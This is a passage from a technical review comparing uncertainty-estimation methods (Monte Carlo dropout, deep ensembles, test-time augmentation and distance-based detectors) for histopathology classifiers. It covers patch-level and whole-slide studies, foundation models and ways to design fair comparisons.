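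Oh and colleagues object to the prostate test. Colorectal tissue gets into prostate biopsies because the organs are close together, and its presence does not necessarily change the correct label. A classification of "no prostate cancer" may be right, in which case a high uncertainty score is a false alarm. They accept that colorectal tissue should be flagged if it could alter the patient's treatment.

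### Why networks agree about tissue none of them has seen

A classifier learns a boundary between its training classes. Its confidence depends on which side of the boundary a patch falls and how far away it is, not on whether the training set contained anything similar.

Suppose two networks reduce each patch to the same two features. Healthy training patches lie near (1, 1) and tumour patches near (4, 1), so only the first feature, x₁, separates them. One network computes the gap between its raw tumour and healthy outputs as 2x₁ − 5, and the other computes it as 2.2x₁ − 5.4. For a tumour patch at (4, 1), the gaps are 3 and 3.4, which give tumour scores of 0.95 and 0.97.

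Suppose a patch of an unseen tissue lies at (5, 3). The gaps are 5 and 5.6, and both tumour scores are above 0.99. The networks are more confident about this patch than about real tumour, and they agree, so predictive entropy and mutual information are both close to zero.

An ensemble would detect the patch if its members also used the second feature but weighted it differently. Random starting weights can cause such differences. But the training images hardly vary in that feature, so the training loss does little to preserve or remove the differences, and weight decay pushes all the weights on the feature towards zero. Dropout passes can differ even less.

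Real networks can be this confident about obviously foreign tissue. Meleti and Nirschl (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes*, trained a ResNet-18 to classify white blood cells and then gave it images of heart tissue. The AUROC for telling the two apart by the softmax score was 0.386. A value below 0.5 means the network tended to be more confident about the heart tissue than about the blood cells. Ten dropout passes raised the AUROC to 0.495, still no better than guessing.

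### Measuring distance in feature space

Instead of asking how close a patch is to the boundary, a detector can ask how close it is to the training patches. *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (2022) draws the same contrast for CT scans: most uncertainty methods describe boundaries between predictions, while distance describes whole regions. Its measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

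D = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

where *f* holds the patch's features, μ is the average of the training features and Σ describes how those features vary together. For a classifier, the usual version takes the distance to the nearest class average. The formula counts a deviation as large if the training patches rarely vary in that direction.

If the two features of tumour patches in the example are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.25, the unseen patch at (5, 3) lies √((1/0.5)² + (2/0.25)²) = 8.2 from the tumour average. If the features are also normally distributed, about 99% of tumour patches lie within 3 of that average. This marks the patch as unusual even though every network classifies it as tumour, and computing the distance takes only one forward pass.

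This works only if the features still distinguish the unseen tissue from tumour. If the network had discarded the second feature as useless for predicting its labels, the unseen patch would be at a distance of only 2 from the tumour average and would be mistaken for ordinary tumour.

A spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, the method that Meleti and Nirschl tested, tries to prevent such losses. It limits how strongly each layer can stretch the differences between images, which stabilises the features. It also replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. These are some of their AUROCs for separating new images from familiar ones:

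| Training images | New images | Single network | Monte Carlo dropout | Distance-aware network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White blood cells | Heart tissue | 0.386 | 0.495 | 1.000 |
| White blood cells | Colorectal tissue | 0.394 | 0.405 | 0.998 |
| White blood cells | White blood cells, other laboratory | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.981 |
| Amyloid plaques | White blood cells | 0.497 | 0.499 | 0.856 |
| Amyloid plaques | Colorectal tissue | 0.664 | 0.666 | 0.845 |
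| Amyloid plaques | Amyloid plaques, other dataset | 0.464 | 0.467 | 0.448 |

The distance-aware network won by a wide margin wherever the new images showed a different tissue. But these are easy cases, since a laboratory is unlikely to give heart tissue to a blood-cell classifier by accident. The paper also counts a high AUROC on the other laboratory's blood cells as a success, but these are a familiar subject, and flagging cells that the network can classify correctly is a nuisance. For the same reason, the AUROCs below 0.5 on the second set of amyloid plaques, which has the same labels, are not a concern.

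Goetz (2022), in *Uncertainty estimation for out-of-distribution detection in computational histopathology*, had already found that a distance-aware method outperformed both Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles in predictive performance and calibration on clinical tissue images, although both measures declined on novel samples for every method. Goetz also found clear limits to rejecting unfamiliar samples with an uncertainty threshold. Distance awareness therefore seems to help, but not enough to make a classifier safe on new tissue.

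### Held-out tissue classes

Oh and colleagues ran the most informative comparison, because they tested both tasks on the same networks. They used two public collections of H&E patches. BreakHis has eight types of breast tumour, four benign and four malignant, and NCT-CRC has nine types of colorectal tissue, such as fat, muscle, mucus and tumour. For each test they removed two BreakHis classes or three NCT-CRC classes from training and checked whether the uncertainty score separated these from the familiar classes. They repeated this with different classes until every class had been held out.

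Some of these classes are much harder to detect than others. Fat looks unlike everything else in NCT-CRC. Muscle and the fibrous tissue around a tumour look alike, so a network trained on only one could easily mistake the other for it.

To test error detection, the researchers damaged images of the familiar classes with blur, colour changes and other faults, then checked whether the score separated wrong answers from right ones. They measured this with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 100% for a perfect ranking of errors and 0% for a useless one. They chose it over AUROC because they wanted a measure that does not depend on the classifier's accuracy.

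They compared four-network ensembles with nine detectors that need only one network. Three of the nine measure how unusual a patch's features are. One uses the Mahalanobis distance, and another uses the distance to one of the nearest training patches. The third, ViM, finds the main directions in which the training features vary and measures how much of a new patch's features lies outside them. It then combines this measure with a score from the network's raw outputs.

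The table shows results on NCT-CRC for two networks. The ResNet-50 was pretrained on 19 million unlabelled tissue patches with a method called SwAV, and the vision transformer was pretrained on ImageNet photographs.

| Job and network | Softmax score | ViM | Ensemble, entropy | Ensemble, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out classes, ResNet-50 (AUROC) | 0.809 | 0.886 | 0.844 | 0.786 |
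| Held-out classes, transformer (AUROC) | 0.860 | 0.872 | 0.907 | 0.874 |
| Errors, ResNet-50 (rejection ratio) | 61.7% | 53.2% | 62.6% | 50.4% |
| Errors, transformer (rejection ratio) | 75.1% | 51.6% | 74.9% | 62.1% |

With the ResNet-50, ViM was clearly better than the ensemble at recognising held-out classes but clearly worse at finding errors. With the transformer, however, the ensemble's entropy was best at recognising held-out classes, and the plain softmax score matched the four-network ensemble at finding errors.

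The wider results follow the same pattern. Oh and colleagues tested 14 combinations of network design and pretraining on each of the two collections, 28 in all. ViM detected held-out classes better than the softmax score in 25 cases and better than the ensemble's entropy in 23, but it detected errors better than the softmax score in only 3. This is strong evidence that the two tasks need different scores, although the 28 comparisons share images and are not independent.

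A feature-based detector measures how far a patch's features are from those of the training set, which makes it good at finding new tissue but poor at finding errors. A patch near the boundary between two classes may look typical of the training set and so have a low distance, even though the network could easily misclassify it. The softmax score is low for such a patch. Conversely, a blurred image may have unusual features and still get the right label.

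On held-out classes, the ensembles' entropy was better than the softmax score in all 28 combinations. Some of that gain comes from the choice of score. With the SwAV network on NCT-CRC, a generalised entropy computed from a single network reached 0.828, about halfway between the softmax score's 0.809 and the ensemble's 0.844.

Mutual information did worse than entropy on held-out classes in 19 of the 28 combinations, even though it is interpreted as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Networks that are biased towards the same class will agree about an unseen tissue, which makes mutual information low, but entropy can still reflect any uncertainty they share.

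Pretraining often mattered more than the choice of detector. A ResNet-50 trained from random weights reached 0.649 with ViM on NCT-CRC, compared with 0.886 after SwAV pretraining. This fits the idea that distance-based detection depends on rich features, although the network without pretraining was also much less accurate.

Oh and colleagues averaged ten training runs for each result but, as one of the paper's peer reviewers pointed out, did not report how much the runs varied, so small gaps in the table may be noise. Oh and colleagues suggest using ViM to detect new tissue and the softmax score to detect errors, both from one network, instead of using an ensemble. An ensemble is still more accurate. ViM needs the network's internal features and a set of training images, which a hospital with a locked commercial product will not have.

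### A lung cancer comparison that does not settle the question

Fayjie, Borah and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning for Lung Carcinoma Classification*, trained networks to separate lung adenocarcinoma from healthy lung. They compared a ResNet-50 with dropout, an ensemble of five different network designs, and few-shot learning, which classifies an image by its distance to the average features of a few labelled examples. Their tests included three kinds of image with a disease absent from training, each mixed with healthy images. These are the average entropies:

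| Test images | Single network | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble | Few-shot learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung adenocarcinoma (familiar) | 0.021 | 0.030 | 0.031 | Not tested |
| Lung squamous cell carcinoma | 0.564 | 0.532 | 0.390 | 0.308 |
| Colon adenocarcinoma | 0.686 | 0.596 | 0.477 | 0.497 |
| Chest X-rays with pneumonia | 0.886 | 0.861 | 0.593 | 0.575 |

Entropy rose on all the unfamiliar images, as it should. However, the paper's tables mark lower entropy as better and so favour the ensemble and few-shot learning, even though low entropy is a fault when the task is to recognise a new disease. Averages also cannot show how well entropy separates individual unfamiliar images from familiar ones, so the table does not prove that the single network is best either.

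The paper gives detection AUROCs for squamous cell carcinoma of 0.806 for the single network, 0.906 for Monte Carlo dropout, 0.975 for the ensemble and 0.979 for few-shot learning. It reports the same four numbers as classification results, so they probably measure how well each method separated cancer from healthy tissue. In that case, the ensemble did well by classifying an unfamiliar carcinoma as cancer, not by flagging it as unfamiliar. Few-shot learning also had the advantage of five labelled examples of each class from the test collection, so the tissue was not entirely new to it.

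### Test-time augmentation and newer detectors

The main patch studies of test-time augmentation, by Pocevičiūtė and colleagues and Mehrtens and colleagues, used images from new hospitals and scanners, but every patch still belonged to one of the training classes, "tumour" or "healthy". The 2020 lymphoma study, the lung cancer study, the held-out-class benchmark and the blood-cell experiments did not include test-time augmentation. Outside microscopy, Kahl and colleagues found that it often detected unfamiliar images better than dropout, so it is worth testing directly on unfamiliar tissue.

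*StaDis* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes the most similar method in pathology, a detector designed for this task. It runs an image and an altered copy through a network and measures the distance between their features instead of comparing their scores. This could reveal changes that the softmax hides. For example, if an alteration moves the gap between the raw outputs from 5 to 7, the tumour score only rises from 0.993 to 0.999. The detector came first in 23 of 38 experiments and second in 10, on tasks that included abnormal tissue and rare cases. These results are encouraging for altering the image, but they do not show that the usual spread of scores would work.

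Kahya and colleagues compared 40 existing detectors on features from pathology foundation models, but did not include Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles or test-time augmentation. Their classifier separated the two main lung cancers. With one feature vector per slide, the AUROC for recognising pancreatic cancer from the same consortium was 0.809 for the softmax score, 0.874 for ViM and 0.911 for the Mahalanobis distance. The benefit of the Mahalanobis distance depended on the features. When the classifier instead learned to combine patch features itself, the AUROC for the Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.618, below the softmax score's 0.644.

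Their own detector compares each slide with a reference point for every known class, built from one example slide and a written description of the disease. It treats a slide unlike all the reference points as unfamiliar. It reached 0.966 on the pancreatic slides but only 0.870 on rare lung cancers, where the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.797. Laboratories probably most need to catch rare cancers of a familiar organ, and these were the hardest cases for this detector too.

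Distance scores also perform worse than the older methods on some kinds of data. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) tested classifiers that use electrical brain signals to identify which movement a person is imagining. Monte Carlo dropout was the best method overall at recognising held-out movements. A nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC about 0.09 lower than dropout and 0.04 lower than deep ensembles. Brain signals are very different from tissue images, but the result is a reason to test a distance score on held-out tissue before relying on it.

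## Do the results hold for whole slides and foundation models?

On whole slides, deep ensembles usually help a little and Monte Carlo dropout adds little or nothing, much as they do on patches. There is less evidence for slides, and almost none of it covers test-time augmentation. Current slide classifiers are also designed differently from the networks in the patch studies, which limits what each method can vary.

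### From thousands of patches to one diagnosis

Most current systems start with a pathology foundation model, a large network pretrained on tissue patches without diagnostic labels. One of them, Virchow2, has about 632 million weights and trained on 1.7 billion patches from 3.1 million slides. Its weights then stay fixed, and researchers train only a small network, called the head, for the diagnosis they want. A slide goes through four steps:

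1. Software cuts the slide into patches.
2. The foundation model turns each patch into a feature vector, typically a list of about 1,000 to 2,500 numbers.
3. The head combines these vectors into a single vector for the slide.
4. The head's last layer turns the slide vector into a score for each diagnosis.

The head learns by multiple-instance learning, in which only the slide has a label, such as "metastasis", and nobody has to outline the tumour. In the attention-based version, the head gives each patch *i* an attention score eᵢ, computed from its feature vector hᵢ. A softmax over all the patches turns the attention scores into weights:

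aᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σ exp(eⱼ)

The slide vector is the weighted average Σ aᵢhᵢ. If two of a slide's 8,000 patches contain tumour, a plain average would give them 0.025% of the weight, and the metastasis would barely affect the slide vector. If the head gives those two patches attention scores of 9 and all the others 0, they have 67% of the weight.

### What is left for each method to vary

Researchers usually apply dropout and ensembling only to the head. Tchokponhoue and colleagues put dropout in three places in the head, while *Re-mixing Embeddings for Patient Augmentation in Data Scarce Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) uses it only in the part that classifies the slide vector. Every dropout pass and every head in an ensemble receives the same feature vectors from the foundation model, so they may all repeat errors that come from it.

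Separately trained heads can still differ more than dropout passes do. An attention head is not linear, so different starting weights can lead to different solutions. *DCMIL* (2025), a system that predicts cancer survival from slides, compared Monte Carlo dropout with 30 models trained from different random seeds. The dropout predictions were more tightly clustered on a few representative colon cancer cases. *DCMIL* interprets this as greater stability, but highly correlated passes would also produce a tight cluster, and the comparison did not test which spread was better at finding errors.

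Test-time augmentation does change the feature vectors, but the foundation model has to encode every altered patch again. Tchokponhoue and colleagues timed each step on ten CAMELYON16 slides. Preparing a slide took 107 seconds, encoding its patches with Virchow2 took 46.5 seconds, and running the head took 0.008 seconds. The first and last rows of the table below are their measurements, and the others are calculated from the step timings.

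| Set-up | Seconds per slide |
|---|---|
| One foundation model, one head | 153 |
| One foundation model, 15 dropout passes in the head | 153 |
| One foundation model, five heads | 153 |
| One foundation model, eight views of every patch | 479 |
| Five foundation models, one head each | 345 |

The main practical objection to deep ensembles is that they multiply the computation, but this no longer applies if only the heads differ. In that case, test-time augmentation, previously the less demanding option for a laboratory that could not train more networks, requires the most computation of the three methods.

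### Eight views make little difference to a slide

In *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?*, Chen, Foit and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the extra encoding by averaging predictions over all eight exact views of each patch. They tested nine pathology foundation models and six general-purpose image networks on four sets of tissue patches. Balanced accuracy rose by an average of 0.30 percentage points with the pathology models and 1.28 points with the general-purpose networks.

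The pathology models' predicted class rarely changed between views because their feature vectors lay further from the boundary between classes. The vectors changed about as much between views as those of the general networks, so the pathology models do not seem to have learned to ignore orientation.

With the pathology models, the entropy of a single ordinary prediction separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.849. It also predicted which patches would change label after averaging over the eight views, with an AUROC of 0.950. The ordinary softmax score therefore already contains much of the information that disagreement between the views could provide. Chen and colleagues use this to save computation by running the extra views only for high-entropy patches. On a patch dataset with 31 classes, augmenting 21% of the patches kept about 85% of the gain in accuracy.

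The whole-slide experiment used attention heads trained on four CAMELYON17 centres and tested on 100 slides from the fifth, which used a scanner absent from the training data. Averaging predictions over augmented views changed the AUROC for slide diagnosis by no more than 0.003 in either direction (95% interval, pooled over six networks). On prostate biopsies, agreement with the pathologists' grades was 0.901 with the extra views and 0.905 without.

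Chen and colleagues explain that the head already averages over hundreds or thousands of patches, so small changes in individual patches cancel out. Only about 0.1% of the patches would have changed label, too few to move the slide's score even though the head gave them a lot of attention. The cancellation should be weaker on a slide where nearly all the attention falls on two tumour patches, and a missed diagnosis is also most likely on such slides.

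These slide tests measured accuracy, not error detection. If averaging hardly changes the slide scores, a mean-based uncertainty score will hardly change either. Even a small spread between views could still rank the slides usefully, but this is untested.

### Microsatellite instability in colorectal cancer

Mehrtens and colleagues followed their patch experiments with a smaller one on whole slides. The task was to recognise microsatellite instability, a build-up of errors in short repeated stretches of DNA, which affects the choice of treatment. They used 322 colorectal cancer slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public American collection, and 59 of these came from tumours with the instability. The 60 test slides came from two centres that supplied no training slides.

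They first gave every tumour patch the label of its slide and trained an ensemble of five networks on the patches. To classify a slide, they averaged the most confident 1% of its patch scores. This reached an AUROC of only 0.62 for the diagnosis. An attention head on fixed features reached 0.72, so they used that for the uncertainty experiment. The features came from a ResNet18 pretrained on everyday photographs, so the system is similar to an earlier form of the foundation-model pipeline.

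Rejecting the most uncertain slides raised accuracy, as it had on patches. An ensemble of five heads did better than one head, but ten dropout passes did not. Mehrtens and colleagues did not evaluate test-time augmentation at the slide level.

The result agrees with most of the patch evidence, but it is weak by itself. The paper plots the curves without reporting their numerical values. If the test slides had the same mix as the whole collection, only about 11 showed the instability, so each one would shift the accuracy for that class by nine percentage points.

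### Confident lung cancer diagnoses from 30 dropout passes

The best slide-level results for Monte Carlo dropout come from the classifier for two types of lung cancer in *Uncertainty-Informed Deep Learning Models Enable High-Confidence Predictions for Digital Histopathology*. It does not use a foundation model or an attention head. The researchers trained a whole network on patches from 941 TCGA slides, with a dropout rate of 0.1 after each of its two final hidden layers, and used it as follows:

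1. Run each patch through the network 30 times. The average is the patch's score, and the standard deviation is its uncertainty.
2. Discard the patches whose uncertainty is above a patch threshold.
3. Average the scores and the uncertainties of the remaining patches to get those of the slide.
4. Withhold the diagnosis if the slide's uncertainty is above a slide threshold.

They chose both thresholds to maximise Youden's index, treating high uncertainty as a test for a wrong answer:

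J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A threshold that flags 70% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.80, so J is 0.50. Earlier studies had often picked a threshold after looking at the uncertainties of the slides they were testing on, which flatters the result. Here the researchers split the training slides into five inner folds, found the best thresholds in each, and kept the lowest patch threshold and the highest slide threshold. They then applied these unchanged to slides from elsewhere:

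| Test cases | Accuracy of ordinary network, all cases | Share given a confident diagnosis | Accuracy of confident diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancers, several institutions | 85.3% | 66–100% | 97.5% |
| Lung cancers, Mayo Clinic | 94.1% | 71–95% | 100% |
| Squamous cell cancers of other organs | 98.6% | 66.0% | 99.8% |
| Adenocarcinomas of other organs | 76.3% | 59.4% | 95.2% |

The ranges in the first two rows cover networks trained on different numbers of slides, while the accuracies are for the largest training set.

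The thresholds worked less well on the 4,015 tumours that were neither type. The system withheld a diagnosis for 78.5% of them but confidently mislabelled the other 862. In cross-validation, it also gave no benefit when one cancer was ten times as common as the other in the training slides. The researchers could not tell whether the imbalance or the small number of slides from the rarer class caused this.

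These are large gains on outside data, and the method of setting thresholds is a good model for other studies. But the paper describes deep ensembles and test-time augmentation without testing either. It also compares accuracy on the confident cases with accuracy on all cases, and any score even moderately related to errors would look good in that comparison. The study is good evidence that dropout can pick out reliable diagnoses, but to show that 30 passes do this better than one, the researchers would also have had to reject the same share of cases using the ordinary network's softmax score and compare the results.

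### Five heads or five foundation models?

Five heads that use the same foundation model all lack whatever that model fails to represent. A natural remedy is to use five foundation models, whose mistakes should be less correlated because they differ in training slides and design. DICE, a system developed by Tchokponhoue and colleagues, does this. It gives each model its own attention head and trains the heads jointly with two extra loss terms. One term pulls the heads' predictions towards each other, and the other aligns their slide vectors.

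The researchers tested it on CAMELYON16, CAMELYON17 and PANDA, a collection of about 10,000 prostate biopsies in six grades. For comparison, they ran Monte Carlo dropout with 15 passes at a rate of 0.25, and an ensemble of five heads on one foundation model. "Late fusion" in the table means averaging the scores of five foundation models, each with a separately trained head.

F1 combines the share of positive calls that are right with the share of actual positives found, and higher is better. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −ln(score of the correct class), here multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

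| Method | PANDA F1 | PANDA NLL | CAMELYON16 F1 | CAMELYON16 NLL | CAMELYON17 F1 | CAMELYON17 NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, one head | 72.8 | 58.0 | 96.3 | 14.8 | 80.6 | 60.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 72.3 | 56.3 | 95.2 | 15.9 | 79.0 | 68.6 |
| Five heads, one foundation model | 73.8 | 53.8 | 95.8 | 12.1 | 79.5 | 60.3 |
| Late fusion, five foundation models | 73.4 | 53.3 | 96.2 | 11.7 | 78.9 | 54.2 |
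| DICE without vector alignment | 73.6 | 54.6 | 96.2 | 12.2 | 79.3 | 50.5 |
| DICE | 76.6 | 48.9 | 96.4 | 11.5 | 77.2 | 54.6 |

Five heads beat Monte Carlo dropout on both measures in all three collections, although several of the gaps were smaller than the variation between training folds. Monte Carlo dropout had a lower F1 than the single model in every collection. On PANDA, its NLL was slightly better than the single model's, equivalent to raising the typical score of the correct grade from 0.56 to 0.57, compared with 0.61 for DICE.

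The first three rows use whichever foundation model had the best F1 on the test slides. A laboratory would not have this advantage, because nobody can know which model will be best before testing. DICE's lead on PANDA may therefore be slightly understated.

Five heads and late fusion give the cleanest comparison of heads with foundation models, because both simply average five separately trained heads. They perform nearly equally on PANDA and CAMELYON16. On CAMELYON17, late fusion has a better NLL and a slightly worse F1, but the NLL varied by about 10 between folds. Using different foundation models therefore helped surprisingly little by itself. DICE improved on PANDA only with the term that aligns the slide vectors, and the same term lowered its F1 on CAMELYON17 from 79.3 to 77.2, below every other method in the table.

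The evidence for DICE is stronger for error detection. Tchokponhoue and colleagues used Cliff's delta, which equals twice the AUROC minus 1, to measure how well predictive entropy separated wrong diagnoses from right ones. On PANDA, DICE had the highest delta of the methods tested, at 0.65, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.83. On CAMELYON17, the version of DICE without vector alignment did best, but its delta of 0.40 corresponds to an AUROC of only 0.70. CAMELYON16 had too few errors to analyse.

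Like the lung cancer researchers, they also set rejection thresholds on validation slides and applied them to the test slides. On CAMELYON17, the thresholds improved the test results only for the two versions of DICE. The thresholds for Monte Carlo dropout and the five heads worked on the validation slides but transferred poorly to the test slides. A threshold that works on one set of slides may therefore fail on another, even when both sets come from the same collection.

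Test-time augmentation was not among the baselines.

### Disagreement between foundation models as a warning

*When Foundation Models Disagree* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses five foundation models but does not train them to agree. Each model has its own classifier, built with *nnMIL*, which feeds the classifier different subsets of each feature vector and measures how the predictions vary. This is another way to get several predictions from one foundation model with little compute. On a colorectal collection, rejecting the 10% of slides with the highest uncertainty cut the error rate from 5.0% to 2.0%, so roughly a third of the rejected slides were errors.

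CALIFUSE, the system of Shen and colleagues, computes its confidence from two equally weighted parts. The decision part takes a vote among five models. If all five choose the same diagnosis, it keeps the prediction of the most confident model. If only some agree, it averages the predictions of the two most confident models that chose the winning diagnosis, and if no two agree, it averages all five predictions. It then converts the entropy of the result into a confidence between 0 and 1. The evidence part uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare all the models' predictions for separate chunks of the slide, and lowers the confidence when they differ.

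The vote can discard the disagreement it is meant to capture. Suppose that four models give a slide a tumour score of 0.95 and the fifth gives it 0.05. The decision part averages two scores of 0.95 and reports a confidence of 0.71, the same as if all five had given 0.95. Only the evidence part can then reflect the disagreement. If every chunk gets the same score as its slide, that part falls from 1 to 0.51, and the overall confidence falls from 0.86 to 0.61.

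Shen and colleagues tested CALIFUSE on seven tasks. The table compares it with the best single foundation model, chosen in hindsight for each measure, and with a plain average of all five models.

| Task | Error AUROC: best single | Average | CALIFUSE | ECE: best single | Average | CALIFUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple-negative breast cancer | 0.641 | 0.537 | 0.734 | 9.8% | 8.9% | 5.9% |
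| Papillary bladder cancer | 0.559 | 0.483 | 0.584 | 21.0% | 16.6% | 8.4% |
| Kidney cancer, 3 types | 0.677 | 0.641 | 0.851 | 5.0% | 3.4% | 4.2% |
| Sarcoma, 6 types | 0.586 | 0.525 | 0.665 | 34.4% | 33.5% | 17.5% |
| Glioma, 4 types | 0.707 | 0.706 | 0.823 | 15.5% | 12.9% | 7.2% |
| Brain tumours, 11 groups | 0.807 | 0.746 | 0.882 | 3.8% | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Brain tumours, 30 types | 0.651 | 0.587 | 0.778 | 20.9% | 19.0% | 7.6% |

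CALIFUSE detected errors best on all seven tasks, with about the same balanced accuracy as the plain average. It did worse only in calibration on kidney cancer, where its expected calibration error was 4.2%, compared with 3.4% for the plain average. That gap is smaller than the variation between folds, and it reversed when the researchers used three or four foundation models instead of five. Shen and colleagues still suggest recalibrating the scores if a laboratory needs to use them as literal probabilities.

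The plain-average baseline averages the models' scores to choose the diagnosis, but it computes its confidence by averaging the models' individual confidences. In the example where one model disagrees, each model is 95% sure of its own answer, so the average confidence would stay at 0.95 if it came from the softmax scores. An ordinary deep ensemble would average the tumour scores first and get 0.77, which reflects the disagreement. Some of CALIFUSE's lead may therefore come from how the baseline computes confidence. The comparison also leaves out Monte Carlo dropout, several heads on one foundation model, and test-time augmentation, so it cannot show whether disagreement between foundation models is a better warning than disagreement from these methods, which take less compute.

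### The missing comparison

No slide-level study seems to have tested all three methods on the same pathology foundation model. Tchokponhoue and colleagues test dropout and ensembles of heads. Chen and colleagues test test-time augmentation, but measure only its effect on the diagnosis. *Beyond Accuracy* comes close to the right design, but it uses retinal photographs, which don't require combining thousands of patches as whole slides do.

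The largest gap concerns colour. Chen and colleagues varied only the orientation of the patches, although staining appears to matter far more in their results. On colorectal patches, the pathology models' balanced accuracy was 94.0% with standardised staining and 86.9% without it, and using eight orientations added only about 0.3 points in either case. Recoloured copies might expose errors that flips and quarter turns cannot, and they would be most useful on slides from a new hospital. It is unknown whether the effect would persist after averaging over a whole slide, but a staining difference affects every patch in the same direction, so it should cancel out less than the small changes caused by rotation.

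## How should the three methods be compared fairly?

Published comparisons of Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and test-time augmentation often vary more than the method. The single network and the dropout network may come from separate training runs, one method may use ten times as many forward passes as another, and each method may be evaluated on detecting a different set of errors. A fair comparison removes these differences, starting with the networks.

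### One set of trained networks

The simplest way to give the methods the same weights is to train five networks with dropout, each from a different random start, and use them in four ways:

1. Run one network with dropout off. This is the single-network baseline.
2. Run the same network with dropout on, for Monte Carlo dropout.
3. Switch dropout off again and run the same network on altered copies of each patch, for test-time augmentation.
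4. Average all five networks with dropout off, for the deep ensemble.

If the baseline, Monte Carlo dropout and test-time augmentation all use the same trained network, any difference between them arises at test time. Separate training runs would add random variation to the comparison. Thagaard and colleagues trained their baseline and dropout networks separately. The dropout network was 0.5 percentage points more accurate than the baseline at the familiar hospitals and 0.5 points less accurate at the new one, but dropout may not have caused either difference.

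Running each single-network method on each of the five networks gives five results per method without extra training. The five networks make only one ensemble, so three independent ensemble results require 15 networks.

Training with dropout can reduce accuracy, and when the methods share weights, the reduction affects all of them. The comparison therefore also needs at least one network trained without dropout, and preferably five, so that the ensemble can also be tested without dropout. If a single network trained without dropout finds errors better than the dropout network does after fifty passes, a laboratory has little reason to use Monte Carlo dropout, even if the passes improve on the dropout network's own softmax score.

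Rounding can also put the baseline at a disadvantage. When a network is very confident, the computer may round the softmax score to exactly 1, so patches with different raw outputs become tied. Jaeger and colleagues tested a vision transformer on one set of everyday photographs and found a misprediction AUROC of 0.889 with the usual 32-bit numbers and 0.944 with 64-bit numbers. On CAMELYON17 patches, 32-bit and 64-bit numbers gave the same AUROC, but storing the raw outputs as 16-bit numbers lowered it from 0.964 to 0.886. Averaging several predictions can break such ties, so rounding could make the other methods look better than they are. Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the raw outputs to 64 bits before the softmax.

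### The same chance to find good settings

Monte Carlo dropout and test-time augmentation have more settings to tune than an ensemble does, so a reasonable rule is to try the same number of configurations for each method and select the best one using the same measure on the same validation patients. That measure should include error detection as well as accuracy.

The choice of uncertainty score is also a setting. A comparison can use one score computed from the mean prediction, such as predictive entropy, as the main result for every method. Researchers who also want to report the best of several scores should choose it on the validation patients, because choosing it on the test slides favours whichever method has the most scores to pick from.

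Training and validation patches should come from different patients. Mehrtens and colleagues randomly assigned 75% of patches to training and 25% to validation, so patches from one slide could end up in both sets. Neighbouring patches share a patient, a stain and often a tumour, so a network can do well on such a validation set by memorising the slides. A hyperparameter search using these patches could easily lead to too low a dropout rate. The search also did not tune the alterations for test-time augmentation, which came from the training recipe.

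Tchokponhoue and colleagues came closer to equal tuning. They allowed each method 20 trials on each CAMELYON collection and 10 on the larger prostate collection. On CAMELYON17, they kept each patient's slides together. However, they chose the settings by how well the system diagnosed the validation slides, and they ran Monte Carlo dropout at a rate of 0.25, which their search did not include.

### Equal passes and equal cost

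Pocevičiūtė et al. and Mehrtens et al. both gave the ensemble fewer predictions than the other two methods, so their comparisons mix the effects of prediction quality and the number of predictions. Reporting results for every method at one, five, ten and fifty passes would separate these effects, although the ensemble would be limited to the number of networks available.

Even with the same number of passes per patch, an ensemble takes more computation overall because it needs more training. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues trained each network for up to 100 rounds of 131,072 patches, or 13.1 million patches. As a rule of thumb, training on a patch takes as much computation as three forward passes, so training the four extra networks would take the equivalent of up to 157 million passes. On a slide with 8,000 patches, an ensemble that uses five passes per patch instead of fifty saves 360,000 passes,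 so it would make up for its extra training after about 440 slides. If test-time augmentation worked just as well with five copies as with fifty, the ensemble would save no passes and never make up for that training.

The classifier's design can greatly change how long each method takes. Extra dropout passes take little time if dropout comes only before the last layer, and so do extra heads on a foundation model. Measured time per slide and training time are therefore more informative than the number of passes.

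The comparison should include combinations of methods at the same budgets. For example, each network in an ensemble of five can classify a differently augmented copy of the patch, which still takes only five passes. Mehrtens and colleagues tested ensembles with dropout and with test-time augmentation, and the combinations sometimes did better than either method alone and sometimes worse. If each network made ten predictions, as in their tests of a single network, a combination used 50 passes per patch, compared with five for the plain ensemble, so any gains might have come from the extra passes.

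The equal-compute comparison should also include a larger single network. A laboratory that can train five networks could instead train one larger network with about the same total computation, and its softmax score might detect errors just as well.

### Whose errors should the methods find?

The ensemble and the single network predict different labels for some images, so they make different errors. Researchers can test every method on the single network's errors or test each method on its own errors.

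In the earlier example of ten patches, the single network misclassifies the most uncertain patch and the fourth most uncertain. Suppose an ensemble corrects the first of these errors and makes no new ones. Its uncertainty ranking could stay the same, or the corrected patch could move from most uncertain to least uncertain.

| Measure | Single network | Ensemble, same order | Ensemble, sure of its correction |
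|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| AUROC on the single network's errors | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| AUROC on the method's own errors | 0.875 | 0.667 | 0.778 |

Both ensembles are better than the single network, but neither AUROC improves. When AUROC is computed on the ensemble's own errors, it no longer includes the easily detected error that had raised the single network's AUROC, because the ensemble corrected it. When AUROC is computed on the single network's errors, the correction doesn't raise the ensemble's score. The score even drops sharply in the last column, because the corrected patch still counts as an error and the ensemble is confident about it.

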